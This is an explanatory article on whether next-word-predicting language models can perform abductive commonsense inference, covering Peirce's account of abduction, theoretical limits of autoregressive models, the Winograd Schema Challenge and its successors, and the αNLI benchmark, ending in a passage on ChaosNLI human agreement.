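# Language models, abductive commonsense inference and the limits of next-word prediction

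## What abduction is, and what next-word prediction trains

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Abduction is inference from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. People do it often, mostly without noticing. Since 2019, researchers have been testing whether language models can do it too.

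In 2019 the model RoBERTa reached 90.1 per cent accuracy on the Winograd schemas, short passages in which the reader must say which noun a pronoun refers to. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes that accuracy as human-like. Yet when Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, asked models to choose the likelier of two explanations for an everyday event, the best model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concluded that the systems that did best on the Winograd schemas had shown they could resolve pronouns, but not that they had common sense.

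Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, pointed to word order as a cause of language models' difficulty with abduction, since models write from left to right while an explanation often has to fit something that comes later. By late 2026, good models match people at choosing between two explanations. But they are far larger than the models of 2019 and go through more kinds of training, so their success does not show what next-word prediction contributed.

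### Inference to an explanation

Jenny cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window open a crack. When she comes home, the house is a mess. Most people who hear this story, which opens the paper by Bhagavatula and colleagues, think of a burglar, though the story mentions none. A neighbour's dog might also have made the mess. A late bus would not explain the mess, and a wild party would explain it but fits badly with a house that Jenny had just cleaned and left empty. So a good explanation has to account for the later observation and be believable given the earlier one.

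The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave this kind of inference its name and a three-line form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out. In paraphrase:

> We observe a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, we would expect C.
> So there is some reason to suspect that A is true.

Here C is the mess and A is the burglar. The last line gives Jenny grounds for suspicion, and perhaps for checking the drawers, but no proof.

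Abduction differs from deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. If every house in the street has an alarm, and Jenny's house is in the street, her house has an alarm. Induction relies on frequencies and doesn't guarantee its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Louise, a Flemish college student: 96 per cent of such students speak both Dutch and French, so presumably Louise does. Abduction doesn't guarantee its conclusion either, but it relies on the hypothesis explaining the facts, so Jenny can use it without statistics about windows left open a crack.

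The border between induction and abduction is not sharp. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what they have seen, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction in general as a special case of abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, gives the two the same entry for every logical property it compares. Language models learn from the statistics of text, so anyone who argues that statistics can never amount to explanation needs a sharper border than philosophers have agreed on.

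New facts can overturn an abductive conclusion even if all the old facts remain true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry have had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and then someone sees them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. But if we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the row and the jogging both happened. In deduction, by contrast, adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. An abduction question in a test therefore has a right answer only relative to the information it gives the reader, and adding a detail can change that answer.

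Peirce's schema also has a gap, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958. The hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so someone must have thought of the burglar before the schema can be applied. The schema therefore cannot describe how new ideas arise, although Peirce had said that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces them. Frankfurt considered reading it as a filter for choosing which hypotheses deserve a test, but rejected this too because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that only a handful of those might explain it satisfactorily. The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) includes an interpretation that Peirce meant both coming up with hypotheses and picking some for scrutiny.

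Researchers who work on language models have mostly treated abduction as having two parts. Salimi and colleagues, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, define it as generating candidate explanations and then selecting the best one. Bhagavatula and colleagues had already built a task for each part from a single collection of stories, ART. In αNLI a model chooses between two given explanations, and in αNLG it writes one.

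Selection can find at most the best of the explanations already proposed. If nobody has thought of the true one, the result is what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by supplying the candidates, so a model could do well on it and still never come up with the burglar explanation unprompted.

### Predicting the next word

In next-word prediction, a model is given the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next, or strictly every token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "so long and thanks for". An imaginary model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the next word is "all", the model adds it to the context and predicts again, now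 giving 0.77 to "the".

The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for a whole text:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

For the two words "all the" after that opening, the product is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule is exact and holds for any probabilities over texts, which matters below.

Training uses the same probabilities. For each word in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. With natural logarithms, the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82 for "all" and −ln 0.77 ≈ 0.26 for "the", which makes 1.08 for the pair. If the text had continued with "that", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.08, the loss for that single word would have been 2.53. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the average loss, and repeats this over billions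 of words or more.

During training, the model is always given the correct earlier words, even when it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess before going on.

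The loss scores a model's word predictions, not its explanations, so if the model learns about burglars, it does so because this improves its prediction of some word. Suppose a story goes on from Jenny's messy house to the sentence "She called the". A model that has inferred what probably happened will assign a higher probability to "police" than a model that has not, so training encourages abduction to some extent. It is hard to say how much, because the loss is an average over all words, and most words in most texts are predictable or unpredictable for reasons unrelated to hidden causes.

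Masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn instead to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Both of the 2019 scores above came from masked models, RoBERTa on the pronouns and BERT on the explanations, so the contrast between them is only indirect evidence about next-word prediction.

A base model has had next-word training on a large body of text and nothing else. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task, such as story openings and endings paired with explanations. In prompting, the user writes a text whose likely continuation is the answer, and the model itself does not change. For example, after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the word "Charles" becomes probable, and after that "Darwin". Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin list three of them: practice on instructions with good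 responses, training towards the responses people prefer, and rewards for correct answers to problems whose solutions can be checked. The first still uses the next-word loss, but on different text, so assistants differ from base models partly in their training data and partly in their training objective.

### What "not enough" could mean

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models produce text from learned associations and perform no abduction at all. In their view, the output looks abductive because the human texts the models learned from encode human reasoning. This objection concerns what counts as reasoning, so performance experiments cannot settle it, even if a model scores perfectly on every test.

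Other critics do predict failures, but "next-word prediction is not enough" can stand for three different predictions.

The chain rule of probability counters the strongest version of the claim, that no model predicting one word at a time could represent the inference. The rule splits the probability of every explanation that sensible people might write for Jenny's mess exactly into next-word probabilities, so a next-word predictor that reproduces the whole distribution exists. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states this for any distribution over sequences, provided the predictor has enough context, memory and computing power.

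Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that for some distributions the next-symbol probabilities are too hard to compute, even though scoring a finished string is easy. One example is a set of texts that each consist of a logic puzzle followed by a correct solution. Checking a finished solution is quick, but a model that writes from left to right must assign a probability to the solution's first symbol, which requires working out whether any correct solution starts that way. If a standard conjecture about computational difficulty holds, no amount of training data makes these probabilities computable for the model unless it grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

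The limit applies to the computation a model does between one symbol and the next. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers a model that keeps appending symbols to a sequence of unlimited length while the window it reads moves along. Such a system can in principle carry out any computation, because it has unlimited room to write intermediate steps. It would also be surprising if a one-line story about a burglar were among the hard cases, so the representation claim starts out weak as an account of everyday explanation.

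The claim about learning is harder to dismiss. The chain rule guarantees that a good predictor exists, but training may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing itself can cause this failure. Because the model sees the correct start of each answer during training, it can often predict the later words by a shortcut from the words just before them, and it then learns nothing from those later words about how to begin. The risk is greatest when choosing the first word requires working out the rest of the answer. If this happens, the model never acquires the skill, so no change of prompt or generation method will bring it out. A low score from one model is poor evidence for the claim, since a larger network or more text might have done better under the same training. It would be much stronger evidence if a model trained on plenty of data for an easy task still failed on new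 examples of that task.

A model may also have learned what it needs but fail to use it when writing word by word. A familiar argument for this is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets 1 per cent of words wrong, it produces a flawless 200-word answer only 0.99²⁰⁰ of the time, or about 13 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but observe that it assumes a nearly perfect next-word predictor, so an outside procedure that checks and backtracks might correct the answer. The calculation also assumes that only one answer is correct, which may be true of a long proof, but there are many ways to say that someone broke in.

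A more interesting problem arises from the fixed ending. Call Jenny's morning O₁, the mess O₂ and a candidate explanation h. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(h\mid O_1,O_2)\propto P(h\mid O_1)\,P(O_2\mid O_1,h)$$

Each factor on the right predicts later events from earlier ones, so a next-word predictor can compute both and choose between two given explanations by comparing two products. Writing an explanation is harder because, to choose even the first word correctly, the model would have to compute, for each candidate, the total probability of arriving at the mess through all the explanations that start with that word.

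Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that sums of this sort are intractable in general. They start from a logical formula and build a model that writes a random 0 or 1 for each variable in the formula. The model then stops if those values make the formula true, and otherwise adds one more symbol before stopping. For the formula "x or y", three of the four assignments work, so the chance of stopping without the extra symbol is 3/4. With m variables, the chance is the number of working assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Each step of the model is easy to compute, but a method for calculating this chance would also count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

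The proof covers exact answers in the worst case, and a plausible sentence about a burglar doesn't have to be exact or solve the worst case. The difficulty is also simple to avoid. Pachet and Roy note that a fixed beginning causes no problem, because the model just continues from it. So one can put both observations, including the mess, in the prompt and then ask for the explanation. The model then needs a good estimate of how people continue a text that contains both ends of a story and a question about what happened in between, and it has that estimate only if it learned it in training.

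## Winograd schemas: the pronoun test that language models passed

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a thesis on language understanding that included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the difference has to come from what readers know about councils, protests and permits.

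Around 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed using such pairs to test machines. He intended the test as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern define a Winograd schema as two sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous reference that is resolved in opposite ways. The program gets one of the sentences and has to pick which of two nouns the pronoun stands for.

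### Why word association was supposed to fail

Levesque wanted questions that a program could not answer just from knowing which words tend to go together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of sentences his rules exclude. One is about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", and it is excluded since pills can't be pregnant. Another is about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it was going so fast", and it is excluded since "racecar" and "fast" often occur near each other in ordinary text.

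The twin format is a second safeguard. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun gives the same answer for both twins, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Because the examiners use one randomly chosen twin from each pair, the program scores 50 per cent on average, the same as guessing. So does a program that relies on any other cue that doesn't involve the changed word.

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour. He had to drop one that said Tom's books were full of mistakes and that some of them were "foolish" or "worthless", because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The standard test set has only 273 items. People scored 92.1 and 96.5 per cent on these schemas in two studies.

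For some years the design seemed to work. The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. It used 60 pronoun questions from books and newspapers, which were meant as a warm-up for the real schemas. Six systems entered, and the best answered 58 per cent correctly.

### How a language model answers

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) uses a next-word predictor to resolve pronouns without training it for that task. For the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the method replaces "it" with each candidate, producing one sentence that ends in "because the trophy is too big" and another that ends in "because the suitcase is too big". The model computes the probability of each sentence by the chain rule, and the candidate in the more probable sentence is the answer.

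There are two ways to do the comparison. Write *s* for the words before the pronoun, *c* for the candidate and *r* for the words after it. The probability of the whole sentence is

$$P(s)\,P(c\mid s)\,P(r\mid s,c)$$

The first factor is the same for both candidates. Full scoring compares the products, while partial scoring compares only the last factor, the probability of "is too big" given everything before it.

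Suppose a model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.02 after "because" and "the trophy" 0.01, then gives "is too big" 0.002 after the suitcase and 0.003 after the trophy. Full scoring multiplies the two probabilities, which gives 0.00004 for the suitcase and 0.00003 for the trophy, so it wrongly picks the suitcase. Partial scoring uses only the second probability and picks the trophy. Trinh and Le found that full scoring often went wrong in this way at the pronoun's position, where the model has not yet seen the rest of the sentence. One of their models got 53.8 per cent of the schemas right with full scoring and 56.4 per cent with partial scoring. In the Bayes formula for Jenny's messy house, partial scoring would keep the second factor, how well the burglar predicts the mess, and drop the first.

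Trinh and Le also checked which words decided the models' choices, by dividing each later word's probability under the right candidate by its probability under the wrong one. In 97 of 133 items, the word that differs between the twin sentences had one of the two highest ratios. The models were therefore often responding to the word that should determine the answer, but not reliably. The best combination, of 14 models, reached 63.7 per cent, and for some of those models Trinh and Le had picked training text that shared phrases with the test questions (though not the answers).

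### From chance to 90 per cent

Scores on the 273 schemas then rose quickly.

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Word vectors, a neural network and knowledge bases | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 next-word models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a next-word model, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
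| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 1,886 pronoun questions | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 40,000 pronoun questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a next-word model, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) reported the BERT result, and *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported both RoBERTa results. About 11 of the 18 points between BERT's score and 90.1 per cent came with the switch to RoBERTa, whose original training used more text. The other seven came from a much larger set of practice questions.

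GPT-3's score is better evidence about next-word prediction than RoBERTa's. RoBERTa is a masked model and had been fine-tuned on tens of thousands of similar questions. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, and it came within two points of RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. However, *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that GPT-3's training text included some of the schemas. Its score of 88.3 per cent may therefore be somewhat inflated, but it is still far higher than systems built specifically for the task had scored three years earlier.

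### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues distrusted the high scores, including their own, because they suspected that even expert question writers leave accidental cues that a large model picks up. So they built a bigger and harder test called WinoGrande.

Crowd workers wrote each pair of WinoGrande sentences around a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, to keep the topics varied. They produced 77,000 questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The researchers then used adversarial filtering to remove questions whose answers simple classifiers could predict from RoBERTa's internal representation of the sentence. This left 12,282 questions. WinoGrande has 43,972 in total, including questions that were filtered out but kept for training.

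On the filtered test questions, RoBERTa scored 59.4 per cent after training on about 800 examples and 79.1 per cent after training on all of the roughly 41,000 available. People scored 94.0 per cent. Sakaguchi and colleagues extrapolated from the learning curve and estimated that a model would need more than 118,000 examples to match people.

That estimate assumed the same model would be used, but later systems used different ones. By 2021 UNICORN, a system built on the larger model T5, had reached 91.3 per cent. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 87.5 per cent with a few examples in its prompt, the highest of the recent scores for the test listed in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, so its score is best treated as a minimum for them.

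The last few points may not measure much, because Kocijan and colleagues found items in the filtered set that break Levesque's rules. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square". In another, Justin has bipolar disorder, Robert has anxiety, and one of them has terrible nerves. By their count, 56 per cent of the filtered items had also lost their twin, which removes the safeguard against answering from cues unrelated to the changed word.

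### Harder versions of the test

Elazar and colleagues restored that safeguard by giving a model a point only if it gets both twins right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent. They retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on 136 pairs from the original challenge. It got 89.7 per cent of the single sentences right and 79.4 per cent of the pairs.

Some drop is inevitable under a stricter rule, so the error counts are more informative than the size of this one. The model got 28 sentences wrong and failed 28 pairs, so each failed pair contained exactly one wrong answer. In those pairs, the model chose the same noun both times even though the crucial word had changed, which is the behaviour Levesque's format was meant to expose. It switched correctly in the other 108 pairs, whereas a program that ignored the changed word would have failed every pair.

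To test whether the model had switched its answers for the wrong reasons, Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the text, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", in which nobody should be able to resolve the pronoun. The model still got 40.4 per cent of the pairs right, 15 points above chance. One of those pairs was the trophy and the suitcase, which is so famous that the model had probably memorised it. With the nouns deleted from WinoGrande, the model scored 31.1 per cent, so the newer test seems to contain fewer accidental cues.

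Elazar and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the changed word, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" after "the trophy is too". The best model, ALBERT, got 57.6 per cent of the original pairs right but only 20.8 per cent of the WinoGrande pairs, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that models pick up most of their apparent common sense from fine-tuning on the practice questions. That may be right for the models they tested, but these were all masked models, and GPT-3 did well without fine-tuning.

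Gevers and colleagues built WinoWhat, a test better matched to next-word models, by paraphrasing WinoGrande's validation questions so that the blank comes at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". Five large models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand and corrected 433. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the paraphrased questions, even though the new order ought to suit a next-word predictor by putting everything it needs before the answer. Llama 2 70B fell from 78 to 70 per cent, Gemma 2 9B from 74 to 68, and OPT 66B from 69 to 58.

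To check whether the models had memorised the questions, Gevers and colleagues searched the public training text of two model families. They found 22 of the WinoGrande questions in the text for Llama 1, but the Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those than on the rest. The Pythia training text contained none of the questions, yet the larger Pythia models also lost accuracy on the paraphrases. So memorised questions do not explain the drop on WinoGrande. They may explain part of a bigger drop on the original schemas, many of which have been on the web for years. On a sample of 100 original schemas, paraphrasing lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 88 to 66 per cent.

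Gevers and colleagues take the drop as a sign that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason. But moving the blank also changed what they measured, which could also explain the drop. On the original questions they used partial scoring, which compares the words after the candidate. With the blank at the end, no words follow, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. This puts a rare or long name at a disadvantage whatever the sentence means, much as full scoring did with "the trophy". They acknowledge this possibility, although they think the new measure is better, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

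*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CR-WSC, a test that keeps the form of the schemas but changes the nouns. For example, it turns a sentence about a man who couldn't lift his son into "The bodybuilder couldn't lift the frail senior because he was so weak." "He" still refers to the person who couldn't lift the other, now the bodybuilder, even though "weak" is more readily associated with the frail senior. Han and colleagues looked by hand for nouns that would make the model Flan-T5 answer wrongly, and found them for 101 of the 273 original questions. They then used a language model to generate more.

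An April 2024 version of GPT-4 got 85.9 per cent of the original sentences right but only 53.9 per cent of the hand-made ones. Scored by pairs, it fell from 80.9 to 37.3 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that word association was helping models on the original test, but it is weaker evidence that they relied on association alone. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 got 76.5 per cent of the hand-made sentences and 68.6 per cent of the pairs right. Llama 3.1 70B went from 31.4 per cent of the sentences with no example to 64.7 with one, and to 78.4 when the prompt led it to restate the problem in abstract terms first, with "PersonX" for the bodybuilder. One example can't teach a model how lifting works, so these models apparently had the knowledge already and often failed to use it when word associations favoured the wrong answer.

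Han and colleagues compare only models, and it would help to know how people do on the same sentences. A sentence about a bodybuilder too weak to lift a frail old man is odd, and some readers would surely misread it, whereas Levesque's rules required sentences so natural that nobody notices the ambiguity.

### Was it a test of common sense?

Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge, had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which they wrote with Kocijan and colleagues, calls this assumption a mistake. The test was easy for people and easy to mark, but it did not adequately measure common sense.

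Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever brute-force methods for one narrow kind of problem. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their choices, but the designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations. Other researchers later wrote right and wrong explanations for the schemas. Kocijan and colleagues reviewed this work and found that models that could resolve the pronouns still seemed unable to tell which explanation was correct.

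In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) argue that resolving ambiguous sentences seemed to test common sense only because of a view of the mind inherited from early AI, in which understanding a sentence depends on a store of knowledge about the world. Without that view, they say, the schemas test linguistic competence. They expect the same of any other test in language, so they think no such test is likely to reveal much about common sense.

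Kocijan and colleagues agree with Browning and LeCun that language models score well on the schemas, but they disagree about what to do next. Kocijan and colleagues want broader tests, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it. For Browning and LeCun, these would still be tests of language, as would a verbal test of abduction. Their argument depends on separating knowledge of a language from knowledge of the world, which is hard to do with the schemas. To decide whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators, a reader needs to know why a council might refuse a permit. If that counts as linguistic competence, the term covers much of what most people would call common sense. But Browning and LeCun have a point about how little a model needs to pass. It can have the right associations for trophies and suitcases and still be unable to pack a suitcase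 or explain why the trophy was left behind.

The schemas also don't test whether a reader can supply an explanation that the text leaves out, which is what abduction requires. Kocijan and colleagues note that the pronoun in a schema always refers to something the text has named. In ordinary speech it doesn't always. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" refers to staff nobody has mentioned. Winograd's sentence even gives the explanation, that the permit was refused because somebody feared violence, so the reader only has to decide who feared it. Jenny's story mentions an open window and a messy house, and the reader has to infer that there was a burglar.

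## Choosing between two explanations: the αNLI test

In αNLI, a reader sees the first and last sentences of a short story and two one-sentence explanations of what might have happened in between, and picks the more likely explanation. For Jenny's messy house, one explanation would be that a burglar broke in.

### Writing the questions

Bhagavatula and colleagues started from ROCStories, a large collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. They kept only the first sentence of each story, as O₁, and the last, as O₂. Five crowd workers then read each pair, and each wrote one sentence saying what had happened in between. The sentence had to be under ten words, simple enough for a child, and free of details the story didn't need.

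Other workers wrote the wrong answers by changing up to five words (four, according to the paper's appendix) in a plausible sentence so that the story became unlikely or inconsistent. They had to stay on the story's subject. In a story about doctors, for example, they could mention health but not aliens.

People who write wrong answers from scratch tend to leave traces, such as extra negations, that a model can learn to detect without using the story. Making small edits to a right answer should leave fewer traces, because the wrong answer keeps most of the same words. Simple classifiers using sentence length, word overlap and sentiment scored 50.6 per cent on the finished test, about the same as guessing, so at least the cruder traces are gone.

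ART's training set has 17,801 stories, with an average of about four plausible and nine implausible explanations per story. The development set, which researchers use to check a model while they are still working on it, has 1,532 stories, and the test set has 3,059. Each story in these two sets has one plausible and one implausible explanation.

Bhagavatula and colleagues used adversarial filtering to choose the pair of explanations for each story. WinoGrande's filtering removed questions, but the filtering for ART kept every story and changed only the answers. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers split the questions at random, trained BERT on one part and used it to score the two explanations for every question in the other. Where the right explanation scored higher, the procedure could swap in another pair from the same story for which BERT's scores favoured the right explanation less.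 The chance of a swap started near 100 per cent and fell to about 20 per cent, so the questions changed less in later rounds.

This makes the test hard for BERT. A pair may be hard because the difference between the sentences is subtle, or because the worker who was supposed to spoil the story didn't, leaving no real difference. BERT's confidence will be low in both cases, so the filter can't distinguish them.

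### Weighing both observations at once

The Bayes formula for Jenny's mess follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(h\mid O_1,O_2)=\frac{P(h,O_2\mid O_1)}{P(O_2\mid O_1)}=\frac{P(h\mid O_1)\,P(O_2\mid h,O_1)}{P(O_2\mid O_1)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the ending given the beginning, whatever happened in between. It is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. Dropping it leaves the two factors in the numerator.

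Bhagavatula and colleagues use the term "linear chain" for a model that simplifies P(O₂ | h, O₁) to P(O₂ | h). Such a model assumes that once we know what happened in the middle, knowing the beginning doesn't help predict the ending. They show how this fails with a story about Carl, who goes to a shop desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

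The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Rude cashier | Only corn tortillas |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event, given Carl's errand | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that an average shopper leaves frustrated after it | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Probability that Carl leaves frustrated after it | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Linear chain: first row × second row | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Full calculation: first row × third row | 0.006 | 0.016 |

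The linear chain favors the rude cashier by 30 to 1, while the full calculation favors the missing tortillas by almost 3 to 1. The calculations differ in only one number, the probability that a shop without flour tortillas would frustrate the customer. That probability is very low for shoppers in general but much higher for a man who came in for flour tortillas.

A next-word predictor doesn't need the shortcut. If it processes the story in order, Carl's errand is still in its context when it assigns a probability to his frustration, though it may not use that information well.

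Bhagavatula and colleagues trained several versions of BERT to measure how much processing the beginning, explanation and ending together helps. The linear-chain version scores the explanation separately against the beginning and the ending, then adds the two scores. The fully connected version processes all three sentences together. Other versions receive the explanation with only the beginning, only the ending, or neither.

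### The scores of 2019

Bhagavatula and colleagues also built a second version of the test, using GPT instead of BERT as the filter. GPT, released in 2018, was the first model in the series that led to ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on both versions, and the left-hand column shows results for ART as published.

| | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.4% | 50.1% |
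| Entailment model | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT | 63.1% | 52.6% |
| BERT, explanations only | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| BERT, explanations and beginning | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| BERT, explanations and ending | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| BERT, linear chain | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| BERT, fully connected | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| People | 91.4% | not measured |

The entailment model was built for an older task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 88.9 per cent on that task but did little better than guessing on αNLI, even after retraining on ART. That fits the difference between deduction and abduction, since neither explanation of Carl's frustration follows from the story.

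The human score that the models were compared with comes from a majority vote of three workers per question (seven, according to the appendix), and a majority is usually more accurate than one person. If three workers made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right only 82 per cent of the time for the majority to reach 91.4 per cent. Their mistakes were surely not independent, because the same questions tend to confuse everyone, so a typical worker probably did better than 82 per cent.

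Much of the 22.5-point gap between people and BERT comes from the filter, so the gap may overstate BERT's failure at abduction. Before filtering, BERT scored 88 per cent and GPT 80. Bhagavatula and colleagues give no human score for the unfiltered questions, so the size of the gap before filtering is unknown. If people would have scored 95 per cent, for example, it was seven points. But BERT may have reached 88 per cent partly by detecting which sentence somebody had edited. The filter removes pairs that are easy for BERT, whether it gets them right for good reasons or bad ones.

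BERT was trained to fill in masked words, so GPT's score is the better evidence about next-word prediction. GPT trailed BERT before filtering and under both filters, even the one aimed at BERT. But GPT was about a third of BERT's size and had been trained on less text, so the gap can't be attributed to the training objective alone. Both models had also been fine-tuned on ART, so we can't tell from their scores how much they had learned from their original training.

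In the rows for partial information, BERT scored 66.6 per cent without seeing the beginning of the story, about two points below its best score. So it made very little use of the beginning on the published test, whereas Carl's story requires using the beginning and the ending together.

The paper's text gives the best score, 68.9 per cent, to the fully connected model, but its table gives that score to the linear chain and 68.6 to the fully connected model. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two are level on the published test. With GPT as the filter, the fully connected model is clearly ahead, by 72.0 to 65.3. Bhagavatula and colleagues attribute this to filtering, which lowers the score of the model used as the filter more than the scores of other models. They had used the fully connected BERT to filter the published test, so the filter removed many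 of the questions on which reading everything together would have helped.

### Where BERT went wrong

Bhagavatula and colleagues sorted 1,000 test questions by keyword. On questions involving emotions, BERT scored 72.6 per cent and people 86.9. On questions about where things are, it scored 65.4 against 91.5, and on questions involving numbers, 56.8 against 88.6. (The paper gives the gap for numbers as 21.8 points, but it is 31.8.) Bhagavatula and colleagues suggest that emotional stories are easier for a model because their wording contains more clues. The result for numbers is uncertain because there were only 44 such questions, of which BERT got 25 right.

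Crowd workers also judged what was wrong with the wrong answer in each of 1,000 questions. In 32.5 per cent, it was unlikely to follow from the beginning. In 45.3 per cent, it could follow from the beginning but was unlikely to lead to the ending. In the remaining 22.2 per cent, the story made sense with the wrong answer, but the other explanation was supposed to be better.

BERT did worst on the questions where both answers made a sensible story, scoring 62.5 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent when the wrong answer clashed with the beginning. Reading everything together seemed to help on the questions with two sensible stories, since the linear chain scored only 58.5 per cent. But the four-point difference amounts to about nine of the 222 questions, so it could be luck.

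More training data seemed unlikely to help, since BERT's accuracy stopped rising after about 10,000 examples. But training on ART first did improve BERT's results on pronoun questions. Its score rose from 72.5 to 86.0 per cent on a set similar to the Winograd schemas, from 70 to 74 per cent on the schemas themselves, and from 65.8 to 67.2 per cent on WinoGrande, which has plenty of training questions of its own. The pronoun tests and αNLI therefore seem to require some of the same knowledge.

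### How far people agree

If a fifth of the wrong answers make a sensible story, readers may disagree about which answer is right. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* by collecting 100 judgements on every question in the αNLI development set. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers two entailment tests.

With that many crowd workers, some will click at random, so Nie and colleagues screened them. Workers first had to answer five easy questions correctly, then practised on 10 to 12 more. About one in ten of their later questions was a hidden check with a known answer, and anyone who scored below 75 per cent on these checks could not continue.

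The majority preferred the explanation labelled wrong in ART on 163 of the 1,532 questions (10.64 per cent). To see whether this was noise, Nie and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to a new group, again collecting 100 judgements on each. The new majority agreed with the first on 97 per cent of these questions but with ART's answers on only 88.5 per cent, so the disagreement with ART was not just noise.

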